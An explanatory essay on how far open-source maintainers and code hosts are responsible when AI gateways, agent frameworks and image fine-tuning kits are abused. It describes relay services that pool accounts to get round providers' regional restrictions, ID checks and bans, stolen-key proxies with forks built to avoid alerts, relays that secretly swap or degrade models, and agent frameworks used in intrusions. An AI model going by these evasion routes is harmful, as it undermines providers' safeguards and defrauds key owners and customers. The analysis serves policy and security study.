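# Responsibility of open-source maintainers and code hosts when AI tools are used for abuse

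## Who writes, hosts and runs open-source AI tools

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, run, change and pass on. Many programs for working with AI models are open source. Some were written for ordinary purposes, but people have used them to commit fraud, break into computer systems or make sexual images of real people without their consent. The question is what responsibility the maintainers of such a program, and the websites that distribute it, have once that happens.

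### Maintainers, contributors, hosts and forks

A project usually starts with one author and attracts other people as it grows. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, lists an author, an owner with administrative rights, maintainers who steer the work, contributors, and the wider community of users. One person can fill several of these roles. The distinction between maintainers and contributors matters most for responsibility. Maintainers decide what goes into the project and publish its releases, while contributors submit code or documentation fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject. Many contributions are tiny and give the contributor no say over what the next release does. In research by Igor Steinmacher and others that the handbook cites, 28% of casual contributions were documentation, such as typo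 fixes.

Maintainers' resources vary considerably. Nick Vidal, who works for the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, writes in its *maintaine.rs 2025 edition* (2025) that maintainers show up "not for profit or fame" but for love of the work. That describes many volunteers, but it fits less well with BerriAI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, a program for routing requests to AI models. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists a registered company, a contact for security incidents and an audit report. A duty that takes such a company an afternoon might take an unpaid maintainer every evening for a month.

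A code host stores a project's source code and distributes copies. SourceForge has done this since 1999 and GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, since 2008. GitLab is another code host. Model hosts do the same for trained models. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) study Hugging Face, which carries models of all sorts, and Civitai, which specialises in image models. A model host may also run models. Visitors to Hugging Face could try some in the browser, on cloud machines that the platform supplied, so the host was much more directly involved in their use than a site that only serves downloads.

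A fork is an independent copy of a project that its new owner can change and publish. Open Source Guides recommends forking to contributors who lose an argument with a maintainer, so forking is normal and not a sign of bad faith. According to GitHub's *Forks*, anyone may fork a public project, and the fork's owner decides who has access to it. Public forks stay public if the original maintainer makes the project private, and if the maintainer deletes it, an active public fork becomes the new parent of the others. Popular tools have many forks. OSS Insight's *songquanpeng/one-api* lists 5,660 for One API, another program for routing AI requests, though this figure is rough because trackers differ. A fork can also become a separate project. New API, which now has its own documentation and users, began as further development of One API, according to Ecosyste.ms' *New API*.

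### What a standard licence grants and disclaims

The MIT licence, published by the Open Source Initiative as *The MIT License*, gives anyone who obtains a copy permission to deal in the software "without restriction", including to change and sell it. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The authors supply the software "as is" and accept no liability for anything that results from its use.

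Under Apache 2.0, as reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor grants a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence. Each also grants a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. Anyone who distributes a modified version must mark the files they changed. Contributors disclaim liability to the user even if they were warned that damage was possible, except where the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

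Neither licence restricts what the software can be used for, and this is deliberate. One of the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that barred surveillance work, for example, would not meet the definition. Some developers of AI models use "responsible AI" licences that do restrict uses, but these fall outside the definition.

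Some maintainers state how they want their software used in separate notices. New API's *Compliance and Acceptable Use Policy* describes the program as meant for personal use, internal teams and private company installations with legal authorisation, and a separate disclaimer tells users to obtain access to models lawfully. These notices make the maintainers' intentions clear, which may matter if someone later accuses them of encouraging abuse, but they do nothing technical to prevent it.

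Changing the licence later does not help much either. One version of New API's documentation, in its *Project Introduction*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, and another gives it as AGPLv3, which obliges people who run a modified version as an online service to share their source code. Whoever obtained a copy under Apache 2.0 keeps the Apache terms for that copy. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in general, a new licence governs new versions, and users may stay on the old version under the old terms for as long as they like. The MIT licence does not mention revocation.

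The disclaimers offer less protection than they appear to. Gagnon and colleagues, several of them practising lawyers, note that in many common-law jurisdictions a disclaimer does not cover gross negligence or fraud, and that in Quebec nobody can waive liability for bodily harm. More importantly here, they add that a disclaimer works only against licensees, the people who took the software under its terms. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image accepted no licence, so the "as is" clause does not settle whether she has a claim against the toolmaker.

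### Gateways, agent frameworks and fine-tuning kits

An AI gateway sits between applications and model providers, the companies that run AI models and charge for access. It holds the access keys, which identify the paying account, and routes each request to a model. One gateway, LiteLLM, advertises a single interface to more than 100 models in its *Getting Started*. Real Python's *LiteLLM* describes the ordinary use, in which a company's platform team installs the gateway to have one key for every model its staff use, then issues each team a virtual key with its own budget and rate limit. OSS Insight's entry for One API calls that program a "key redistribution system", which fairly describes both the platform team's use and a relay service, a business that resells access to models, often without the provider's permission.

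An agent framework lets a language model plan steps and operate other programs. A shop could use one to handle returns, with the model reading a customer's message, looking up the order and preparing a refund for a clerk to approve. Intruders can use the same kind of framework to attack someone else's network.

A fine-tuning kit trains an existing model further on new examples. For image models, the result is often a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes what the model draws. An illustrator might train one on their own drawings to get rough sketches in their own style. An adapter can also make a model depict a particular person, with or without their consent.

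### What each party can see and stop

Suppose a developer publishes a gateway on GitHub, and a stranger installs it to run a scam in which a language model writes to thousands of victims.

Maintainers see very little of this. According to GitHub's *Viewing traffic to a repository*, people who can change a project can see the number of full copies taken, visitors over the past 14 days, the sites that sent them and the pages they read most. Maintainers can also read the issue tracker, the public page where users report errors and ask for features. Either can hint at abuse. A forum that trades in stolen keys might appear among the referring sites, and someone may occasionally describe a scam in a bug report without meaning to, but otherwise maintainers can't tell a scammer's download from any other.

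Open-source software need not report anything back to its maintainers when others run it. According to LiteLLM, usage telemetry (automatic reports on how people use a program) is off by default in copies that others run, and there is no preset address to send it to. Langfuse, which makes an open-source tool for logging what AI applications do, has telemetry in its free version. It also counts downloads of its packaged software, but for those it sees only the download itself. Maintainers' lack of information about how their software is used is therefore partly a design choice, and one that privacy-minded users welcome. Collecting telemetry by default would probably not catch many criminals. Langfuse's free users can turn it off with one setting, and since the code is open, a determined user could delete the part that reports.

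A maintainer can refuse or remove a feature in the next release, rewrite the instructions or shut the project down, but has no control over copies people have already downloaded. Gagnon and colleagues point out that git, the system most code hosts use to store and copy projects, has no "kill switch" and no way for a copy to "call home". In April 2024, Microsoft released a language model, WizardLM 2, on Hugging Face under the Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then, users had already downloaded the model and shared it again.

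The same paper proposes a new family of licences that would let a contributor order everyone to stop using a piece of software, provided the contributor acts in good faith and treats all users alike. It acknowledges that enforcement would rely mainly on notifying users, because there is no technical way to make them stop. A bank might comply with such a notice, but a scammer would ignore it.

GitHub, the host in this example, sees the code, the account that published it and any complaints that come in, so it would learn of the scam only if someone reported it. It can remove the project for every visitor at once, which no maintainer of a much-forked project can do, but no host can switch off a program on somebody else's server. Hosts also have options short of removal. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face a language model that he had trained on posts from an extremist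 message board. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the company's chief executive first suggested leaving it up with more warnings and without the one-click features, and the staff later blocked access.

The operator, meaning whoever installs and runs the gateway, can see the most about how it is used and has the finest control over it. LiteLLM includes central logging, a budget for each key and filters on requests, and the data stays on the operator's own systems. A company that finds an employee misusing its gateway can cancel that employee's key without affecting the others. In the scam, the operator is the criminal and doesn't want to use these controls to stop the abuse. In a relay service, the operator may be a reseller who could monitor customers but chooses not to.

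The model provider sees each request and the key it arrives with, and it can suspend the account. This gives it considerable control, but a gateway can hide which customer sent a request. Requests from a hundred customers can arrive under the operator's one account, and account pooling, which spreads many users' requests over a shared set of accounts or keys, can scatter a single customer's traffic so that no account looks unusual. The operator can also use LiteLLM without an outside provider by connecting it to models on their own machine, and then nobody outside sees the requests. Nor does anyone outside see the use of a fine-tuning kit on a home computer.

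The person harmed sees a message, an empty bank account or an image, and can go to the police, the bank or the site that shows the image. They will seldom learn which software was used, so the maintainer will seldom hear from them. A scam email, for example, does not show which gateway carried the request to write it.

### Three cases that debates run together

Arguments on this subject often go wrong because the two sides have different tools in mind.

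Some tools are made for abuse, such as a program advertised as turning photographs of clothed women into nudes. Its name, instructions and features show its author's purpose, so people can judge it without knowing how it is used. Even in this category, some cases are disputed. When Hugging Face blocked Kilcher's model, one user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers on toxic speech might have had a use for it.

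A dual-use tool has substantial lawful and harmful uses. The gateway is the typical case. Gorwa and Veale stress that a tool can cause harm even if it wasn't built to, because a capable person can adapt general-purpose software that anyone can download.

Other tools were built for lawful use, but people now mostly abuse them. Gagnon and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could begin, in which a model that analyses how people walk is released to prevent accidents at work and others adopt it for mass surveillance. The author's good intentions remain on record, but the abuse share has risen. This is the fraction of the tool's total use that is abusive, counted in a stated unit such as installations, users or harm.

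A tool can go from dual-use to mostly abused, or back, without its maintainer changing a line of code, and the project's traffic page would look much the same before and after. Reading the code can show what the author meant the tool to do, but the proportion of use that is abusive depends on what thousands of operators do in private. Forks make projects harder to judge, because someone can add a feature with no honest purpose to a copy of a respectable project and give the copy a similar name.

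People who agree about tools built for abuse still disagree about the other two cases, and they take three positions. The first is that responsibility lies with the person who misuses the tool, and that publishing lawful code creates no duty to police its users. The second is that maintainers have more responsibility once they know about the abuse and have some practical way to reduce it. The third is that hosts should be the gatekeepers, because they are few, have staff and can act on a project for everyone at once. A person could hold both the second and third positions.

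## How gateways, agent frameworks and fine-tuning kits are abused

Supporters of the three positions rely on largely the same evidence, which is much more complete for gateways than for the other tools. Relay services advertise in public, so researchers can buy access and test them. The evidence on agent frameworks comes from a few incidents that security companies chose to publish. Researchers have studied fine-tuning kits mostly by counting the adapters people made with them.

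### From company gateway to relay service

When a company runs One API for its staff, the gateway checks each request against the team's key and remaining quota, picks one of the company's provider keys, forwards the request and deducts the cost. If the provider rejects the request because that key has reached its limit, the gateway can try another key.

A relay service can use all of these functions without modification. Paying strangers take the place of the company's teams, and the quota becomes a prepaid balance. The retry function, which keeps the company's service running during busy periods, also keeps the relay running when a provider suspends one of its accounts. The company and the relay differ in where their provider keys came from and whether the provider agreed to the resale, and neither fact appears in the code.

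Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about One API in *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit from the German cybersecurity centre CISPA. They list key management, redistribution, request routing and automatic retries as its main features, and judge that these leave more room for resale and abuse than buying from the provider directly. They don't suggest that One API's developers wrote it for resellers.

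### The relay market

Demand for relays comes largely from China, where the American company Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Anthropic requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Relays let customers avoid these restrictions. A relay receives their requests on a server abroad, forwards them as its own and takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chinese developers call such a business a "transfer station".

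Most of the customers Qian describes are ordinary professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade, follows a former loan broker, Chen Kai, who now sells relay access to small businesses that want it for advertising copy, customer service or short AI-made dramas. A relay saves them money and spares many of them the nuisance of opening and paying for a separate account with each provider. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* gives an idea of how common the business has become. In one unremarkable Beijing office building with about 30 tenants, an occupant counted six that sold access to Claude.

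Relays sell access far below official prices. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked 49 relays by discount, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard mistakenly converts this to $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent. The package costs about 0.13 yuan, or roughly two US cents, for each dollar of credit, which fits the top discounts on the list. Most relays discount less than those ten. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%, the same range that ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* reported in 2025, and Chen's relay advertised prices at 30% of the official rate.

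Some of the cheap supply is legitimate. Cloud companies give large customers discounts, and 元变量 points out that reselling discounted access as the platform allows is ordinary wholesale. Other suppliers have set up drama production companies in places that subsidise the industry, claimed the corporate discount and resold the access through a gateway. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* describes relays that split one subscription among 20 people, pool the free credit from accounts registered in bulk, or run on keys that employees of large firms have quietly connected. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) identifies brokers in the United States who buy and resell startups' unused credits.

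Relays also buy accounts with stolen payment cards, which costs them almost nothing, but Qian found it difficult to verify what share of accounts come from this source. That share matters for judging the tools, because relays of both kinds may run the same software, One API. A relay that splits up subscriptions breaks a contract with the provider, while one that uses stolen cards defrauds a third party.

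Relays also put their customers at risk, because they can answer a request with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose and can keep every prompt and reply. Qian reports that several Chinese developers see the stored logs as the real source of profit, since other companies could use them to train models, but she could not establish whether operators sell them systematically. The American side is most concerned about large-scale copying of models this way, known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic described a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and in April a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Qian objects that both statements treat the proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories designed, when a much larger trade serves anyone who wants cheap access.

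Relay prices are easy to check because relays publish them, but accounts of how relays obtain their supply come mostly from people in the trade. Willison (2026), commenting on Lenhard's investigation *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* under the same title, identifies a thread on a Chinese forum as the investigation's principal source. Operators who boast on a forum have reasons to exaggerate, though Lenhard had also seen free-credit abuse first-hand as an engineer on an AI gateway. Qian drew on public discussions and informal conversations.

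Willison writes that relays mostly run One API and its more actively developed fork, New API, and calls both "legitimate API proxy products". *Free tokens for sale*, by Okta, which sells login security, likewise finds that vendors have built sophisticated operations on AI gateways and uptime-monitoring services. Tech星球 reports that ready-made open-source frameworks let one person set up a relay without much technical skill or capital, and that the police have detained at least one operator.

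### What the CISPA audit measured

Zhang and colleagues give the best figures on how relays use open-source gateways. They call these services "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). They counted a service as a shadow API if it sold access using its own credentials, got around the provider's regional restrictions and did not disclose its upstream route.

One study began with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 used at least one relay. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of those relays, which led to more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 relays used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source systems for combining and redistributing model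 access, primarily One API and New API. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

The sample favours relays that researchers use and mention in public code, so it may not represent the trade as a whole. A bigger limitation is that 11 of 17 is the share of relays that run on such gateways, while measuring abuse would require the share of gateways that are relays. Zhang and colleagues left out self-hosted gateways that forward a user's own key, which is the setup many honest users of One API have.

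A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university runs one of the 11 services, using New API, and its catalogue marks some models as coming from unknown sources. Giving laboratory members one key for many models is close to the ordinary use of a gateway, but the service meets the definition of a shadow API because of where its access comes from.

For the second part of the audit, Zhang and colleagues tested whether relays deliver the models they advertise. They bought access to three services and requested eight models from each. They checked each model by fingerprinting, which compares an unknown model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. At two services, requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 produced answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In a controlled trial,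 the method wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the advertised model was supplied and missed 5% of substitutions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was also less accurate through the relays. It answered 83.82% of questions on a medical licensing test correctly through the official interface, but about 37% through each of the three relays, even though fingerprinting had identified the model as genuine on all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A doctor or student who relied on such a service would have no way to tell that the model's performance had been degraded.

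These results can't be blamed on open-source gateways, because only one of the three services ran on one, New API. That service did best, with two mismatched endpoints out of eight, against four and five at the others. The comparison slightly favours it, because the researchers bought only what it labelled official, while it resold from more than 54 suppliers, some of them openly labelled as unstable or of undisclosed origin. Even so, relay operators can evidently cheat without One API. Accounts of the audit sometimes confuse its two parts. Qian, for instance, writes that the researchers audited 17 proxies and found widespread model swapping, when they catalogued 17 and tested three.

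### Tools made for pooling accounts

One API is a general gateway that resellers adopted, but some newer projects' own descriptions are closer to the resale business. beam's *Wei-Shaw/claude-relay-service* reproduces the summary of Claude-Relay-Service, which describes a self-hosted relay that combines subscriptions to Claude, OpenAI, Gemini and other services. The relay supports "carpooling", in which several people share subscriptions and split the cost. The listing shows about 13,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

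CLIProxyAPI takes tools that providers offer for coding, such as Claude Code, and presents them as a general interface that other software can call. OSS Insight's *router-for-me/CLIProxyAPI* quotes the project's promise that users can "enjoy the free Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5, Claude model through API". The project has accepted sponsorship from relay services, and one sponsor gives a discount to customers who enter the tool's name as a promotional code. A maintainer who accepts such sponsorship can't easily claim not to know about the relay trade, though the sponsorship doesn't prove anything about how a particular relay behaves or what most users do with the program.

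Some users of these tools also have more modest aims. Qian notes that some Chinese developers built their own Claude proxies and published instructions so that others wouldn't have to trust a relay with their private data. Two friends who share a subscription through Claude-Relay-Service may be breaking the provider's terms, but they aren't defrauding anyone the way a seller of stolen access does.

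Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports on UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia. The group used Claude-Relay-Service to pool multiple Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share their cost, and used CLIProxyAPI for similar pooling.

Google observed the group using the tools, but it does not describe what the group asked the models to do through them, or whether any government suffered a breach as a result. Its table of tools lists CLIProxyAPI and Claude-Relay-Service as gateways that "could enable" resale and mask traffic "when used maliciously". This wording describes a capability. The table also includes Cherry Studio, a desktop program for chatting with language models, because, Google says, such clients lower the technical barrier for abusers. Being listed is therefore weak evidence of a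 project's purpose. In the same report, another China-linked group tried to use a GitHub script whose purpose is much harder to defend than a gateway's, since it registers premium accounts in bulk and gets past the checks meant to stop this.

Google's researchers recommend that providers analyse network data associated with gateways that aggregate accounts. Qian is less hopeful about enforcement. She argues that banning an account cuts off neither the customers nor the merchants who supply accounts, and that a new proxy can appear within hours.

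The threat-intelligence company SOCRadar cites a 2026 count by a publication called The Weather Report, which identified eight public GitHub projects that "openly facilitate unauthorized API resale" and had about 172,000 stars in total. SOCRadar notes that the eight include CLIProxyAPI and Claude-Relay-Service. The tools are therefore well known, and people can find them without searching criminal forums. The star count doesn't measure how many people run the tools or resell access, because starring a project takes one click and many people who do it never install the program. "Openly facilitate" is also a judgment, and people who share Willison's view of general gateways would apply it to fewer of the projects.

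### Proxies that run on stolen keys

Some relays use stolen keys. Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls the theft of credentials to run language models at the owner's expense "LLMjacking". Its *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) examines proxies built on OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that passes requests to several model providers. Access to one of these proxies cost $30 for 30 days.

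Sysdig captured the proxy's published usage statistics 4.5 days after a restart. In that time, the proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and about 2.2 billion tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. It held 32 OpenAI keys and four from other companies. Its counter showed a cost of about $21,900, but Sysdig recalculated it as almost $50,000.

The higher figure is Sysdig's estimate. The counter priced every token at the lower rate for input, the text that a model reads, while Sysdig used the midpoint between that rate and the much higher one for output. Nearly all the difference comes from one expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. Input tends to far exceed output in a long conversation because the model typically rereads earlier messages before each reply. The true cost was therefore probably closer to the lower figure, which is still a large bill for less than a week.

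The evidence that the keys were stolen is indirect, because Sysdig did not trace them to their owners. Sysdig found more than a dozen proxies that used stolen credentials, and it says that many of the hundreds of keys on a different proxy were likely stolen. It assumes the keys on this proxy were stolen too, and describes the owners of compromised accounts as paying for the use. The assumption is reasonable, because nobody could profitably sell a month of such use for $30 while paying for it.

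The program's ordinary purpose is less clear than One API's. Its documentation describes a proxy for various providers' models, which an honest user could run with their own key. Sysdig found that operators had modified forks of it for LLMjacking, including versions advertised for stealth that run without generating alerts and change what the proxy logs. Someone who adds a feature to hide a proxy from the owner of a stolen key makes that choice independently of the original author. Many of the end users belonged to online communities that use language models for sexual content and role-play with invented characters, and they wanted cheap access.

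Victims can face much larger bills. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. It doesn't name the software the thieves used in either case, so these losses can't be attributed to any open-source project. Stolen access can also harm people other than the account's owner. Microsoft has sued a group that it accuses of using stolen credentials to make abusive images.

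Gateways are attractive targets for thieves because they hold the keys to every provider their operators use. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several open-source projects, including the gateway LiteLLM. Google's researchers say the group inserted a program that steals credentials, then made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with extortion gangs. The victims included both LiteLLM's maintainers and the people who installed the software. Maintainers are better able to prevent this kind of harm than to police relays, by taking care over who can publish a release and what goes into it.

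### Agent frameworks in intrusions

An agent framework lets an intruder automate a series of steps that a person would otherwise do one at a time. The language model runs a program that scans for vulnerabilities, reads the result, chooses the next program and repeats the process. Professional testers do the same to the systems of clients who hire them, and most of the frameworks that appear in reports of attacks were written for such testers.

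HexStrike lets a language model choose and run programs from a large collection of existing security tools. Strix is a framework that uses several cooperating agents to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Google's researchers recently analysed a suspected China-linked group that deployed both against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined HexStrike with a memory system that recorded findings about the targets, which let the agent switch between tools based on its own reasoning. The group used Strix to identify and check vulnerabilities automatically.

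This is the firmest evidence of misuse for either tool, since Google reports their use against particular targets. Google doesn't say whether the group got into either system. It infers from how the group had set up its tools that such frameworks can find weaknesses at scale with little human oversight, but one incident can't show how often that works. Earlier, in September 2025, the security company Check Point reported in *Hexstrike-AI* that people on underground forums were discussing how to use HexStrike against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Such posts show that some people wanted to use the tool this way, and perhaps that they tried, but they are poor evidence that it worked.

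The case against Villager is even weaker. Villager is a penetration-testing framework from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. It lets a language model direct established security programs to break into systems in order to test them. The AI security company Straiker drew attention to it in *Cyberspike Villager* (2025), after about 10,000 downloads in two months from the main public index of Python software. Straiker worried that criminals would widely adopt Villager, as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool. It also connected Cyberspike's earlier products with known hacking tools, which gives some reason to doubt the group's intentions. But Straiker's evidence consisted of the software, its origins and the download count. The wave of attacks was a prediction, and automated systems can account for a good part of any download count on a public index.

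Intruders have also adopted frameworks that were not written for security work. Google's researchers saw state-linked groups experiment with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that automates tasks on a user's own computer, alongside systems made deliberately vulnerable for practice. They interpreted this as an interest in refining attacks before using them. Students also learn security by practising on their own test systems, so the conduct looks suspicious mainly because of who was doing it, which OpenClaw's maintainers could not have seen from the code or a bug report.

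Another example is a plugin on GitHub that gives Claude Code a digest of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. With the digest, the model reads code more like an experienced tester. Google saw threat actors experiment with the plugin, but a company's reviewers could use the same digest to find mistakes before release.

Together, these cases are a small part of what intruders do with AI. Google's researchers say intruders most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Those uses need no agent framework, so much of the activity in Google's report would continue even if every framework maintainer shut down. Frameworks matter more for the smaller set of attacks in which a model does the work itself.

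### Adapters that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted products of fine-tuning kits by searching the public listings of Hugging Face and Civitai for add-ons to image models that depict identifiable people. It found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

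Many of the adapters were LoRA adapters, which, according to Hawkins and colleagues, can be made with as few as 20 images and a powerful home computer in about 15 minutes. Before such kits existed, it took a specialist to make a model that could reliably draw a particular stranger.

The researchers read the listings' metadata, such as titles, tags and descriptions, but did not observe what people generated after downloading. They inferred a sexual purpose where the listing indicated one, as many did, and the most explicit listings would be hard to explain innocently. Other adapters of real people may have been used for parody, fan art or film tests. The 96% figure makes it unlikely that such uses account for most of the total, because satirists have no special reason to focus on women.

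Download counts are also a rough measure. Fifteen million downloads across 35,000 adapters averages about 430 each, but popular adapters probably had far more and many obscure ones very few. The number may matter little for the person depicted, because one download by a former partner or a classmate can do more damage than a thousand by strangers.

In a larger study of Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic examined more than 40 million images and over 230,000 models. They found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and many models meant to imitate real people. The images users posted are better evidence of actual use than a count of listings, though people who make sexual images of someone they know have good reason not to post them on a public site. Both studies cover the period before Civitai banned depictions of real people in May 2025, so neither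 measures how many such models are available today.

The counts cover adapters and the sites that hosted them, and provide much less evidence about the kits. An illustrator can use the same program as a man who trains an adapter on a colleague's holiday photographs, just with different pictures. The illustrator may never upload the result, and a count of public listings would miss that use. A kit whose users published thousands of abusive adapters could therefore still have mostly harmless users. The author of an abusive adapter is in a different position, having chosen the person, gathered the pictures and put that person's name on the listing.

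## The view that responsibility lies with whoever misuses the tool

Long before anyone resold access to language models, free-software developers had concluded that publishing a program creates no duty to police its users. American civil-liberties lawyers reached much the same conclusion from free-speech law.

### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The free-software movement holds that the people who use a program should control it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users must have: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The GNU Project originally listed only the last three, but realised around 1990 that the freedom to run the program was more basic than any of them.

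Freedom 0 covers any person or organisation and any purpose, and users don't have to tell the developer anything. In the GNU Project's words, "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose". The concern behind this is that if users don't control a program, its developer controls them through it.

Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, defended freedom 0 in 2012 against developers who wanted licences to ban certain uses. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that a ban on fraud would be unnecessary, because fraud is already a crime and a free licence is no defence to it. He argues that a ban on torture would fail because licences are enforced through the state, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence or have the lawsuit dismissed.

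Other bans would impose one developer's morals on everybody. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence forbidding any use that caused pain to vertebrates, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. An operating system combines hundreds of components, so if each author added a ban, users would have to check every ban before each task. Stallman expects most people would switch to proprietary software instead.

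He also thinks such bans are wrong in principle. People use pens to write all sorts of things, including orders to torture a dissident, and nobody thinks the pen's maker should control what they write.

The point about fraud applies directly to the relay trade. A licence condition would in theory let the maintainer sue where the police did nothing, but someone would have to find the defendant first, and most of the operators in the CISPA audit were anonymous. The pen analogy is weaker because a pen maker has no further dealings with a pen after selling it, while maintainers keep publishing releases, answering questions and deciding which features to add.

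Stallman tells developers that they decide what their software can be used for when they choose its functions, and that they needn't write features suited to activities they disapprove of. The GNU Project accepts code that arbitrarily rejects some inputs, because users remain free to remove it. The maintainer of a fine-tuning kit could therefore build in a check against training on pictures of real people, and the kit would still be free software.

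### Why open-source licences may not discriminate

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives official reasons for the two clauses that rule out use restrictions. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so that the widest range of people can contribute. Clause 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, mainly to stop licences from shutting out commercial users. Neither reason has much to do with crime. A licence may remind users of laws such as export controls, but it may not make obeying them a condition of use.

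Bruce Perens, who wrote the definition, gave more political reasons in a 1999 essay published by O'Reilly. The University of California, Berkeley had released a circuit-design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens thought this laudable under apartheid, but the ban outlived apartheid, and people with copies under that licence still had to pass the ban on. On clause 6, Perens argues that software must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group, because their dispute should be settled in Congress.

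Perens also answers authors who feared that criminals would modify their programs. He writes that criminal law already covers this, and that it's a mistake to think a licence must tell people not to commit crimes.

The South African case is good evidence that a ban can outlast its reason, because it happened. But it is evidence only against putting restrictions in licences. Neither definition obliges a maintainer to accept a contribution, help a relay operator with a fault or keep publishing, so a maintainer could refuse all three and the project would remain open source.

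### Source code as speech

In the United States, a constitutional argument also supports this position. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, so if source code is speech, the government needs a strong justification for stopping people from publishing it.

The best-known case concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The State Department classed it as a munition that he needed a licence to export, and later Commerce Department rules treated posting such code on the internet as export. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also operate a machine, but the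 majority replied that this doesn't remove its protection as speech.

The majority stressed the limits of its ruling. It struck down a scheme that required permission before publication, gave officials unlimited discretion and provided no court review. The judges wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that computers run. Snuffle was also incomplete and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component, whereas a gateway is ready to run. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, not to discuss it.

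The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing could take place. The opinion no longer binds any court, so people who cite *Bernstein* are relying on its reasoning.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that worked on Bernstein's case, has applied the argument to the developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, or program that hides who sent money to whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean state hackers and ransomware gangs had laundered money through it. GitHub then removed the source code and the main developers' accounts. EFF represented Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who published a fork so that students could keep studying the code.

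EFF argued that a ban on publishing code with a particular function targets content, so courts would permit it only if it were the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Even under the looser test for rules that don't target content, the government would have to show that the ban would reduce the harm. EFF said the ban would not do so, because the compiled program would keep running on the Ethereum blockchain whatever Green published.

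EFF did not dispute the laundering. It later put the allegedly illegal share of Tornado Cash's actual uses at about a third, and still objected that removing the code had hindered Green's teaching. It concluded that people must not be held responsible for later unlawful use of software "merely because they contributed code". The argument about the blockchain doesn't apply well to gateways. Each relay operator has to get the software from somewhere and install it, so removing it from GitHub would at least inconvenience new operators.

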